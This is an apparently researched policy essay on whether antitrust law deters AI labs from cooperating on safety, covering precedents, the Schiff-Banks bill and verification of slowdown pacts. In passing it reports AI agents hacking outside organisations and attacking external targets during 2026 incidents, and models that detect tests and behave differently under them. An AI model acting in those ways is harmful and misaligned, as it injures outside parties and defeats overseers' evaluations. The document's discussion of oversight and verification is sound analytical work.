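Nobody could file before the act existed, so there is no count from before 1984 to compare with later ones. The earliest filings suggest that some rivals were already cooperating. The Department published 22 notices in February 1985, the second-highest monthly total in 14 years. Link and colleagues attribute them to a backlog of ventures that had begun before 1985, so they excluded January and February 1985 from their analysis. A group of American computer and chip makers founded one well-known joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in 1982.

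The count also depends on how quickly officials process the notices. In the second half of 1995, the Department reorganized the office that handled them, and Link and colleagues estimate that this cut the number published by about 80 percent while it lasted. In December, just after the reorganization, the Department published 24 notices, the most in any month they studied. A reader who saw only the monthly figures might mistake this for a sudden rise in companies' interest in joint research.

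A more basic problem is that companies decide separately whether to form a venture and whether to file. Since the rule of reason applies without a filing, a venture gains little by filing if its lawyers think a lawsuit is very unlikely. The Department of Justice also uses the notices to tell the public who belongs to the venture and what it does, which some companies would rather keep from their competitors. So filings may fall because companies are cooperating less, or because they worry less about antitrust law and no longer bother to file.

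Each venture also counts once, whether it is two companies sharing a laboratory for six months or a dozen spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Link and colleagues had no data on how much the ventures spent or whether they discovered anything.

The count also leaves out projects that never started, and ICLE thinks legal uncertainty does most of its harm by deterring such projects. A low number of filings therefore doesn't prove that the law does no harm.

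### Sharing cyber threats after 2014 and 2015

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a statement reassuring companies about sharing information on cyber threats. The statement didn't change the law, and its advice wasn't entirely new. In 2000 the Department had told the Electric Power Research Institute that it had no plans to challenge a program for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. If some companies were still nervous 14 years later, its assurance to the energy industry had evidently not been enough for companies in other industries.

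Congress went further less than two years after the statement. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, private companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange information about a cyber threat or help one another deal with it. Unlike the agencies' statement, the exemption protects companies from their customers' lawsuits. The act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition.

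The act also required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up a way for companies to send threat information to the government. In 2016 the department launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system through which computers exchange "indicators", such as the internet address an attack came from. The department's inspector general has tracked its use, and DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

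| Year | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 74 | not given |
| 2017 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2024, the system lost about two-thirds of its participants although the exemption hadn't changed, so the 2020 figures alone don't show that the exemption succeeded. DHS OIG blamed the decline on inadequate outreach by the agency that runs the system.

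The volume of sharing is even less informative. FedScoop reported that it fell by 93 percent from 2020 to 2022. The agency partly attributed the drop to a federal partner that stopped sharing because of security concerns about transferring its data, a decision unrelated to antitrust law. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

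More indicators don't necessarily mean better protection. A list of a million suspicious addresses is little help to a bank if nobody explains which ones are still dangerous. Participation was still growing in 2019 and 2020, but DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information.

The system is also a poor measure of what the antitrust exemption achieved. A company that sends a warning to the government isn't making an agreement with a rival, so it already had little to fear from Section 1. The exemption matters more for warnings that companies send to one another, and many of those never pass through the government's system. Banks, for instance, have had their own center for sharing threats since 1999, long before the exemption. The 87 participants in the table also include state governments and sharing centers, some of which pass information on to many companies, so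 the figure isn't a count of companies.

The best evidence about antitrust comes from the joint reports that inspectors general from several departments issued every two years on what still discouraged the sharing of cybersecurity information. In IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the Justice Department's inspector general reported that some companies still believed sharing could raise antitrust issues, almost ten years after Congress had exempted it from antitrust law.

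Some of those companies may have been thinking of information that the exemption doesn't cover. Others probably either hadn't read the act or had lawyers who saw no advantage in relying on it. Either way, a clear statute didn't remove the fear, which is a reason to doubt that an AI exemption would quickly change how cautious companies behave.

Antitrust was also only one of the problems listed. Some companies feared that cooperating with law enforcement would hurt their business or get them into trouble with regulators. Others were tired of receiving so many indicators, and several departments complained that the information lacked context or arrived too late. Repealing antitrust law would not solve these problems.

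Any increase in sharing after the 2015 act is also hard to attribute to the law alone. Hackers had stolen data from large companies such as Target and Sony shortly before it passed, which gave other companies a good reason to share warnings whether or not Congress protected them.

### What happened when the cybersecurity protections lapsed

Congress wrote the 2015 act to expire after ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. Companies could still share information, but the act did not protect anything they shared after that date (Mayer Brown, 2025). Congress restored the act on November 12 in the bill that ended a government shutdown. That bill extended the protections only until January 30, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, and Congress has since passed further short extensions.

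This lapse is a useful test because it tightened the law without any obvious change in the threat from hackers. If the exemption had been essential, companies should have cut back sharply on sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said a year later that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

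Daniel was giving his impression rather than a count, and members of his alliance are probably among the companies most committed to sharing. The lapse was also short, and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the protections. One Senate bill would have made them retroactive. The 2014 statement remained in force, so companies still knew the agencies' views. A permanent repeal might have had a much larger effect.

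Still, his distinction between established and new participants is plausible, and it suggests that legal protection may do more to start cooperation than to keep it going. A company that has shared warnings for years has signed the contracts, trained its staff and seen that it doesn't get sued for sharing them. A company still deciding whether to start must first persuade its lawyers, which is harder once the statute has expired.

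The protections are due to expire again on December 11, 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew them through 2035. Renewal has support in both parties, but Roll Call reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't allow a long-term extension without an amendment on free speech. If an AI exemption had an expiry date, its renewal could also be held up by a dispute unrelated to AI or antitrust.

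### Emergency clearance during the pandemic

On March 24, 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer antitrust questions about health projects related to COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The promise addressed the complaint that such answers usually take months, but it didn't exempt anyone from antitrust law.

In an April 4 letter, the Department told five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it wouldn't challenge their work with the government to find and deliver masks and other protective equipment. The government had already started paying to fly in such equipment, with the first flight on March 29. With that subsidy and a desperate shortage already in place, the distributors would have had strong reasons to help without the letter.

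A second letter, in July 2020, is more relevant to AI because it concerned rivals' technical capabilities. Six drug developers, including Eli Lilly, Amgen and AstraZeneca, were working on antibody treatments for COVID-19. Nobody knew which treatments would succeed, and no single company was likely to have enough factory space to meet demand for a successful one. The companies asked to share information about their manufacturing capacity and raw materials, and they promised not to exchange prices. The Department said it wouldn't challenge the plan.

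Two months later, Lilly and Amgen announced that Amgen would help manufacture Lilly's antibodies. The letter may well have made the companies' early discussions easier, but one company can usually hire another to make its product without special permission. Lilly also had a large prospective customer in the US government, which agreed in October to buy 300,000 doses of its treatment for $375 million.

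Other drug companies cooperated without any such letter. Sanofi and GSK, two of the world's largest vaccine makers, announced in April 2020 that they would develop a COVID-19 vaccine together. In 2021 Merck agreed to help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, in a deal the White House helped arrange. The Department published only a handful of review letters on the pandemic, far fewer than there were joint projects. Counting the letters would therefore miss most of the cooperation, and it wouldn't show which of the projects with letters would have gone ahead anyway.

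Fast review may still have been useful. The antibody makers had good reason to ask first, because they wanted several direct rivals to share information about capacity, which is legally riskier than a contract between two companies to make a vaccine. The pandemic suggests that quick advice can help with a specific, legally awkward plan when companies already want to carry it out.

Congress offered broader protection in an earlier emergency. Many old computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. A 1998 law temporarily exempted companies from antitrust law when they worked together to fix the problem, but not if they agreed on prices or output or boycotted anyone. The law is weak evidence that exemptions cause cooperation, because every company faced the same fixed deadline and would have wanted help even without the law.

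### What this suggests about AI

None of these cases provides good evidence that legal protection alone led rivals to cooperate much more. Companies cooperated when they faced foreign competition, hackers or a shortage of medicines, and often when the government was paying. Legal protection probably made some of that cooperation easier, but the available counts can't show by how much.

The closest equivalent in AI is sharing jailbreaks and warnings about dangerous capabilities. The leading labs already do this through the Frontier Model Forum, so an exemption would probably change their behavior only a little, just as the 2025 lapse apparently made little difference to established members of the Cyber Threat Alliance. It might matter more to developers outside the Forum that have never shared anything. It could also allow cooperation on particular subjects that lawyers have ruled out, such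 as joint countermeasures against distillation, if Congress wrote the exemption to cover them. Daniel thinks the 2015 act already covers much of what companies need to share about AI, but would like Congress to add attacks such as distillation by name.

If Link and colleagues are right about the grants, a legislator who wants labs to develop safety tests together might achieve more by paying for part of the work than by changing antitrust law. Grants may have less influence on AI developers, though. A few million dollars could decide whether a small manufacturer joined a research project in 1992, but that sum is negligible for Google.

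These precedents are weak evidence about an agreement to slow down, which is the main reason AI companies want an exemption. The research act probably wouldn't cover such an agreement, and the 2015 act protects exchanges of threat information, not promises to hold back a product. During the pandemic, companies cooperated to produce more of what their customers wanted, whereas labs that agreed to slow down would be delaying what theirs want. Felstead has suggested amending the research act to allow output limits tied to specific safety risks, but there is no record under that act of how companies would use such permission.

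The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let whole industries write "codes of fair competition" that were exempt from antitrust law, and many of the codes set minimum prices or limited output. The government approved more than 500 codes before the Supreme Court struck down the system in 1935. The Roosevelt administration pressed companies to take part, but many also expected to profit from higher prices. So rivals can respond very quickly to an exemption that lets them do something profitable. Whether AI labs would do the same depends on whether a slowdown would make or cost them money, which could differ between a lab in the lead and one trying to catch up.

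An exemption also wouldn't prevent cheating, which is a much bigger problem for a slowdown than it was for sharing information about cyber threats. A bank that warns other banks about a virus loses very little if they never return the favor.

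## Legal protection available now, and the exemption sought in 2026

An AI lab can reduce its antitrust risk without waiting for Congress. It can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a joint project, or register the project as a research venture to limit the damages it might owe. Neither step brings immunity, but a lab that wants to cooperate and is afraid of being sued has good reason to try them.

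### How to get a business review letter

Companies request a business review letter by writing to the head of the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division and describing their joint plan. *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* requires them to supply all relevant data, copies of every document that would govern the project, and an account of any spoken understandings. The Division can then state whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, or decline to answer.

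Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI want to tell one another which accounts are copying their models. Under the faster procedure described in the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?*, they would have to submit a sample of the information, an explanation of how they would protect each company's secrets, the names of the competitors they were leaving out, and documents that discuss whether the exchange is legal. If they supplied all this at the start, the department's Antitrust Division would aim to answer within 60 to 90 days.

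Answers have usually taken three to six months, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026). The Division can move much faster in an emergency. In April 2020 it cleared two plans to supply medical equipment, one in five days and the other in six, according to White & Case's *For COVID-19 Competitor Collaborations*.

The program was not running for most of the time that AI labs have complained about legal uncertainty. It went dormant in 2021, and a senior Division official, Dina Kallay, announced its return only on July 8, 2026, with what she called an "open invitation" to companies. Morrison Foerster warns that staff shortages could make answers slower than before.

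### What a letter leaves open

A letter covers only the companies that joined the request, and it states only what the Division intends on the day it signs. But the Division says it has never brought a criminal case after saying it did not intend to sue, provided the companies had disclosed everything. That is a real benefit to companies whose lawyers worry about criminal charges.

But the FTC, the states and customers can still sue. The consumers in *Buist* could have filed the same complaint even if every defendant had held a favorable letter. A judge might find the Division's reasoning persuasive but could also disagree with it.

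Asking also carries risks. When the Division answers, it makes the request public, and it normally publishes the supporting documents within 30 days unless the companies show good cause for a delay. If the companies withdraw the request, the Division can keep what they sent and use it. Labs that described a plan to slow down and got an unfavorable answer would have given customers' lawyers a detailed account of the plan. This has been a bigger worry since September, when the leading labs became defendants.

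A letter is therefore too slow for an engineer who has just found a dangerous jailbreak, but it would suit the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly want to set up by early 2027. That plan is specific, the founders are leading rivals, and the body doesn't need to open immediately. A letter would also suit joint countermeasures against distillation, which the Frontier Model Forum's members have avoided discussing.

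### Whether the labs have used these routes

Outsiders can't tell whether a lab has asked for a letter since July, because the Division adds a request to the public file only when it responds. At the usual pace, a request sent in the week the program reopened would get an answer between October 2026 and January 2027. An official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations, which suggests that the labs had not yet described their plans in much detail.

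Filings by research ventures are easier to check because the government publishes them. At least one group that includes AI developers has filed. MLCommons, a consortium that designs tests for AI systems, submitted its first notice in 2020, and its founding members included Google, Facebook (now Meta) and Nvidia. In 2023 it started a working group on safety tests, with Anthropic and OpenAI among the participants. The legal protection covers only activities a venture has disclosed, but the example suggests that registering joint work on safety tests is practical.

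The Frontier Model Forum could also consider filing. Registration is a poor fit for urgent, informal contact, but the Forum's members already have a written agreement, so if the Forum has not registered it, the difficulty of drawing up a contract can't be the reason. Its lawyers may think the exchange is safe enough without a filing, which would be sensible but would also mean that they aren't very worried about antitrust law.

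If a company hasn't asked for a letter, that is only weak evidence that its fear is insincere. The Division issued a little more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, or about five a year for the whole American economy. Most companies that worry about antitrust law hire a lawyer and never write to the government. But AI labs have told the public that the law is a serious problem, so one would expect them to try harder than most to solve it.

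### The missing guidelines

Labs have had less guidance on collaboration since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 without replacing them. The FTC voted 3 to 2 for the withdrawal. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency and is the best-known critic of an AI exemption, dissented.

In 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain, and both a16z and Abbott asked for clearer protection for joint work. Just Security lists RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other research groups among those that asked for AI-specific guidance. The list includes no frontier developers, but it is incomplete, so some may have commented. A developer that wanted clearer rules could easily have told the agencies which projects its lawyers had stopped.

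Guidance on distillation should be the least controversial, since the Trump administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against it. Yet in mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection were still asking for guidance on safety cooperation, and one doubted that today's agencies would handle the task well.

New guidelines probably wouldn't help with a slowdown, since even a16z wanted the agencies to stay suspicious of rivals that share plans for future products.

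### The Schiff and Banks proposal

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. They presented it mainly as a defense against Chinese companies. A one-page summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

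The bill would protect much more than joint work against distillation. It would allow companies to do two things:

1. They could share information or give one another help to deal with a listed security risk.
2. They could agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce such a risk, if they first notified the Justice Department.

The listed risks include theft by a hostile country, help with weapons such as pathogens, serious damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control or shut down. They also include AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of these outcomes substantially more likely. Three labs might well qualify if they agreed not to train a model that could do its own AI research until they had shown they could still shut it down.

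The labs wouldn't need the Department's approval. They could begin once they had described the risk and the restriction in a written notice. The Department would have to keep the notice secret, so a customer might never learn why a new model was late. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

Just Security gives a more modest example of what such a law might allow. The government can currently review a frontier model for 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. Several labs might be willing to allow a longer review but fear that a rival would release its model first. They could all agree to the same longer period, but a court might see that as a limit on output.

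### How much the bill would protect

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The bill allows other purposes only if they are insubstantial. A leading lab would find this condition difficult to meet, because an agreement to slow down might also protect its lead. An email from a sales manager welcoming another six months without a better competitor could put the whole defense at risk.

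The burden of proof also affects the cost of a lawsuit. When a defense depends on the defendant's motives, judges often can't dismiss the case at the start, because the plaintiff is entitled to look for evidence about those motives. The labs might win but still have to hand over their emails and pay for years of litigation.

It is also unclear whether the bill, as currently worded, would fully solve the distillation problem. Its protection for sharing information and assistance doesn't cover boycotts, and labs that jointly cut off suspicious customers could be accused of boycotting them. The labs might instead describe the ban as a limit on the use of AI, which falls under the second permission and requires notice.

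The sponsors broadened the proposal as they revised it. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier House version, protected exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating a delay, but didn't expressly mention agreements to delay. It also let the Justice Department or the FTC remove the protection if either determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill expressly covers agreements and omits that power. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a project, even one undertaken in good faith, by showing that the project would probably increase overall risk.

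This bill had been before the Senate for seven weeks when Amodei asked for his waiver. It is broader than a waiver for safety conversations alone because it would also cover limits on pace. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google among the bill's supporters, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. That doesn't prove that the two companies opposed the bill, but Anthropic would have had a stronger case in September if it had publicly backed a specific text in July.

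Some of the bill's supporters suspect that companies use the law as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said in the same announcement that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Even people who doubt that an exemption would change much could support it on these grounds, because it would at least show whether the companies meant what they said.

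### The attempt to use the defense bill

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, so legislators often try to attach other measures to it. Representative Bob Latta offered his version of the exemption as an amendment in June. Schiff and Banks submitted theirs on July 13, and the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) shows that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning that senators could take it up later.

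Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, but her account suggests that it was no longer secure by then. This was bad timing for its supporters because the public argument over Amodei's waiver had begun five days earlier, and a measure its sponsors had presented as protection against China now looked like a favor to companies that wanted to slow down.

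The contents of the defense bill were still in dispute in November, when Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). The separate Schiff and Banks bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day they introduced it, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists no later action. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026.

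### Official hostility

Ferguson explained his suspicion at Georgetown University on September 15. According to Godoy's report, he objected that companies wanted both regulations that would act as "barriers to entry" for new competitors and permission to cooperate with existing ones. If they got both, they might face very little competition.

Ferguson's argument depends on what the regulations require. The danger he describes would be greatest if start-ups had to pay for the same safety tests as the leading labs. Amodei has supported lighter rules for weaker models, but Ferguson has reason to check whether the final rules include them.

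Other officials seem to share his view. A Law360 headline attributes the phrase "moat-digging" to the Trump administration, in an article about companies that wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. But the same administration had promised to help with distillation and had reopened the business review program, so it doesn't oppose all cooperation, and officials might object less to a narrower measure.

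### Why official encouragement isn't immunity

The labs probably can't rely on officials' approval of some cooperation in place of a statute. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected a similar attempt to rely on officials' approval.

In the mid-1930s, small refiners often had to sell surplus gasoline very cheaply, which pulled down prices across the market. The major oil companies arranged to buy some of the surplus. Federal officials had encouraged efforts to steady the market, and the interior secretary had asked for an industry committee to work on price wars. The companies argued that their program served government policy and that officials had known about it.

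The Roosevelt administration prosecuted them anyway, and the Supreme Court reinstated the convictions of 12 companies and five individuals. The National Industrial Recovery Act had offered immunity for agreements that the President formally approved, but the companies had never obtained his approval for theirs. The Court held that they had no protection even if officials had "winked at" the program, because "Congress had specified the precise manner and method of securing immunity".

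This matters for the White House accord, in which six companies promised to meet regularly about safety standards. If they used one of those meetings to agree on release dates, the President's support for the accord wouldn't make that agreement legal. Even if the current administration chose not to prosecute, a later one could. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring antitrust charges, so an administration that took office in January 2029 could still prosecute an agreement made in December 2026.

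Government encouragement still has some practical value. An administration is unlikely to prosecute people for attending a meeting it arranged, and courts sometimes protect defendants who relied on an official's clear statement that their conduct was legal. That reliance may not protect them when customers sue for damages, because the customers made no such statement.

The government has one formal way to protect an agreement without a new law. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps with national defense. The labs can't start this process without the government. Companies that follow the required procedure have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims. The first Trump administration used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. An agreement to slow down AI would be an unusual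 use of the law, which presidents mostly use to increase production. The attorney general would also have to find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose.

| Route | Who must act first | Suits by federal agencies | Suits by customers and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The companies | The Justice Department states its present intention. The FTC can still sue. | Still possible, with treble damages |
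| Registered research venture | The companies | Still possible | Still possible, but only for actual damages if the venture disclosed the conduct |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The President | Companies have a defense | Companies have a defense |
| Schiff and Banks bill | Congress | Companies have a defense, but the Justice Department could seek an order to stop a project that raises risk | Companies have a defense, including under most state antitrust law |

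The companies can start two of the four routes themselves, but those don't stop customers from suing. The other two offer a defense against such lawsuits, but depend on a government that has been suspicious of the companies' request.

### Whether hostility or neglect explains more

Official hostility makes the labs' fear more reasonable, at least for an agreement to slow down. A general counsel who hears the FTC's chairman say that his "alarm bells go off" has to consider that the FTC might investigate the agreement. She might also expect that if she asked the Justice Department about it, the answer would be unfavorable and plaintiffs could read it. It would be unfair to treat her decision not to ask as proof that she was never worried.

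But the hostility dates from September 2026, so it can't explain why the labs were cautious in earlier years. The withdrawn guidelines and the dormant letter program explain that better. The hostility also does little to explain any reluctance to ask about distillation, which costs the labs money and which the administration wants companies to fight together. Such a request would risk little, because the companies could describe what they wanted to exchange without mentioning any limit on their own products.

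By December 2026 the program had been open again for only five months, too short a time to conclude that the labs are neglecting it. The planned standards body will be a better test. If its founders ask for a letter or register the body before it opens, they will have shown that they take the legal risk seriously enough to spend time and give up some secrecy. If they do neither, they were probably not very worried about the legal risk of joint standards, although they could still have good reason to fear the risk of an agreement on pace.

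## Verification and distrust between rival labs

If Congress passed the Schiff and Banks bill, the leading labs could notify the Justice Department and agree to delay their next models. Each lab would still have to decide whether it believed the others. If one kept its promise while a rival secretly broke it, the honest lab would give up its competitive position and the public would get little extra safety.

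### Responsible development as a collective action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by three OpenAI researchers (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), described this difficulty seven years before Amodei asked for a waiver. It argued that competition can lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they would like. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if they all made a sacrifice, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

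Askell and colleagues begin their argument with ordinary products. A carmaker invests in good brakes because customers avoid dangerous cars, injured people sue and regulators set rules. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it. Careful development also takes longer, which puts a company at a disadvantage if the first to build a new kind of system gains a lasting lead.

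They acknowledged that being first may not be worth much, since a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and wait to see what the market and regulators do. Although they didn't believe that companies care only about profit, they mostly assumed it to study something like a worst case.

They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

1. The developers trust one another.
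2. They all gain a lot if they all cooperate.
3. A developer that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
4. A developer that exploits the others' restraint doesn't gain much.
5. They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

An antitrust exemption would help mainly with the second condition, because the labs would no longer have to weigh the legal risk against what they gain. It would not protect a cautious lab from a reckless one.

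### A game with two labs

In this example, two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers in the table show how well one lab does, counting both its profit and whatever value it places on safety.

| | The other lab slows down | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows down | 8 | 1 |
| This lab races | 10 | 4 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets a payoff of 10 instead of 8 if the other slows down, and 4 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 4, although each would get 8 if both slowed down.

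Now suppose the labs sign a pact to slow down, and the legal risk lowers each lab's payoff by *L*. A lab that signs and then cheats is still a party to the agreement, and customers can still sue it, so it loses *L* either way. If the other lab keeps the pact, a lab gets 8 − *L* by keeping it too and 10 − *L* by cheating, so cheating is better by 2 whatever the size of *L*. If the labs can't check on each other, even a perfect antitrust exemption would leave them with the same incentive to cheat.

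Inspectors can change this. If they catch a cheater with probability *p*, and the cheater then loses *F*, a lab will keep the pact when

$$8 - L \ge 10 - L - pF, \quad \text{which means} \quad pF \ge 2$$

*L* cancels out again. It matters only for the earlier decision to sign. Labs without a pact race and get 4, so signing is worthwhile when

$$8 - L \ge 4, \quad \text{which means} \quad L \le 4$$

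If *pF* is 1, the labs race whether *L* is 5 or 0. If *pF* is 3, they race when *L* is 5 and slow down when *L* is 1. Antitrust law therefore affects the outcome only once verification works. If Congress passed an exemption before the labs could check on one another, it might see no effect and wrongly conclude that the law had never mattered.

The less cheating inspectors catch, the larger the penalty *F* has to be. If they catch half of it, *F* has to be at least 4. If they catch a tenth, *F* has to be at least 20, twice what a lab could get by racing alone. The simplest penalty is for the other lab to start racing again. That takes the cheater from 10 to 4 at worst, a loss of 6, so inspectors would have to catch at least a third of cheating, and catch it before the cheater had built up a lead.

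So far each lab has taken for granted that the other will keep the pact. If it thinks this only has probability *q*, keeping the pact is worth 8*q* + (1 − *q*) and cheating is worth 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) − *pF*, leaving out *L*. Keeping it is at least as good when

$$q \ge 3 - pF$$

With *pF* at 2.5, a lab will keep the pact if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Once *pF* reaches 3, a lab gains nothing by cheating, even if it expects its rival to cheat. Distrust also lowers the legal risk, *L*, that a lab will accept. A lab that is 80 percent sure its rival will keep the pact expects 6.6 from keeping it too, which is 2.6 more than from racing, so it will sign only if *L* is at most 2.6.

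These results depend on the payoffs. If lab leaders believe that racing alone could end in disaster, the payoff for doing so might be 7 instead of 10. A lab would then have no reason to cheat a partner it trusted, and the pact would need no penalties. But a lab would still slow down only if it were at least 75 percent sure its partner would too, because slowing down alone would remain the worst outcome.

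Some labs have slowed down alone, although the table also implies that none ever does. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) after AI agents broke into other organizations' systems in 2026. A short delay may be worthwhile for a lab if it stops a model from hacking outsiders, but a long one probably wouldn't be.

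Law and verification also affect each other more than they do in the game. Courts generally won't enforce an unlawful contract, so labs couldn't sue to collect a penalty unless the pact was legal. The terms that make a pact work also help to prove it exists, so better verification can raise *L*.

### What outsiders can check

A pact needs a promise that somebody can check. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. A promise to "develop responsibly" would be too vague as well. The labs could instead promise to limit how much computing power they use, what they train, how they use unreleased models internally, or how fast their methods improve.

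Computing power is the easiest thing to observe because a lab can't easily hide a data center, even if it may be able to hide the training run inside. Since 2025, the research group Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to publish estimates of the capacity of frontier data centers. Cloud companies also know how many chips they rent out. Anthropic rents some of its chips from Google, one of its main rivals, so Google knows something about Anthropic's capacity, but Anthropic can't learn about Google's capacity in the same way.

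Counting a lab's chips doesn't show what they are being used for. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers for a program to score, and it also produces answers when it serves customers. A lab training a model this way could therefore claim that its data center was busy with ordinary customer demand.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check the training run itself. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training, the developer would keep detailed records, and inspectors would rerun small pieces of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale development. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring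 devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary tools.

Baker and colleagues wrote about agreements between countries. A pact among American labs should be easier to check, because a US agency or court can question employees under oath. For now, employees may be a better safeguard than hardware. Many engineers would have to keep quiet to hide a frontier training run, and more than a thousand lab employees signed the July letter about pacing.

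A lab could keep its promise not to sell a new model and still use that model internally to build the next one. Charlotte Stix and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that such internal deployment lacks outside scrutiny. Tests shortly before release come too late to help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside targets, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

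Outsiders have made some progress on verification. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR could therefore put all four rivals through the same examination without their having to show one another anything. But the pilot covered only one month, and a pact would need continuous checks.

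The speed of progress is the hardest thing to measure, because a lab can get better models from the same chips by finding better methods. METR studied this question at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

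If the labs had agreed to improve their models no faster than 1.5 times the old rate, METR could not have said for certain whether Anthropic had kept the agreement. Anthropic would have cited the 1.1 figure, and its rivals would have cited the 2.9 figure. METR had access to internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff, so an inspector who got less cooperation from the lab would probably do worse.

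The labs could avoid this problem by agreeing on a checkpoint, such as a score on a shared test, instead of a speed. A checkpoint is easier to verify, although some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. They would check that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. According to Constantin, Anthropic promised them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

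Antitrust law doesn't restrict a lab's own decision to admit evaluators, so the terms on which it admits them are good evidence of how much scrutiny it will accept.

Anthropic started giving a METR team this access in October and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that OpenAI first published its own principles for assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before publication. OpenAI then announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

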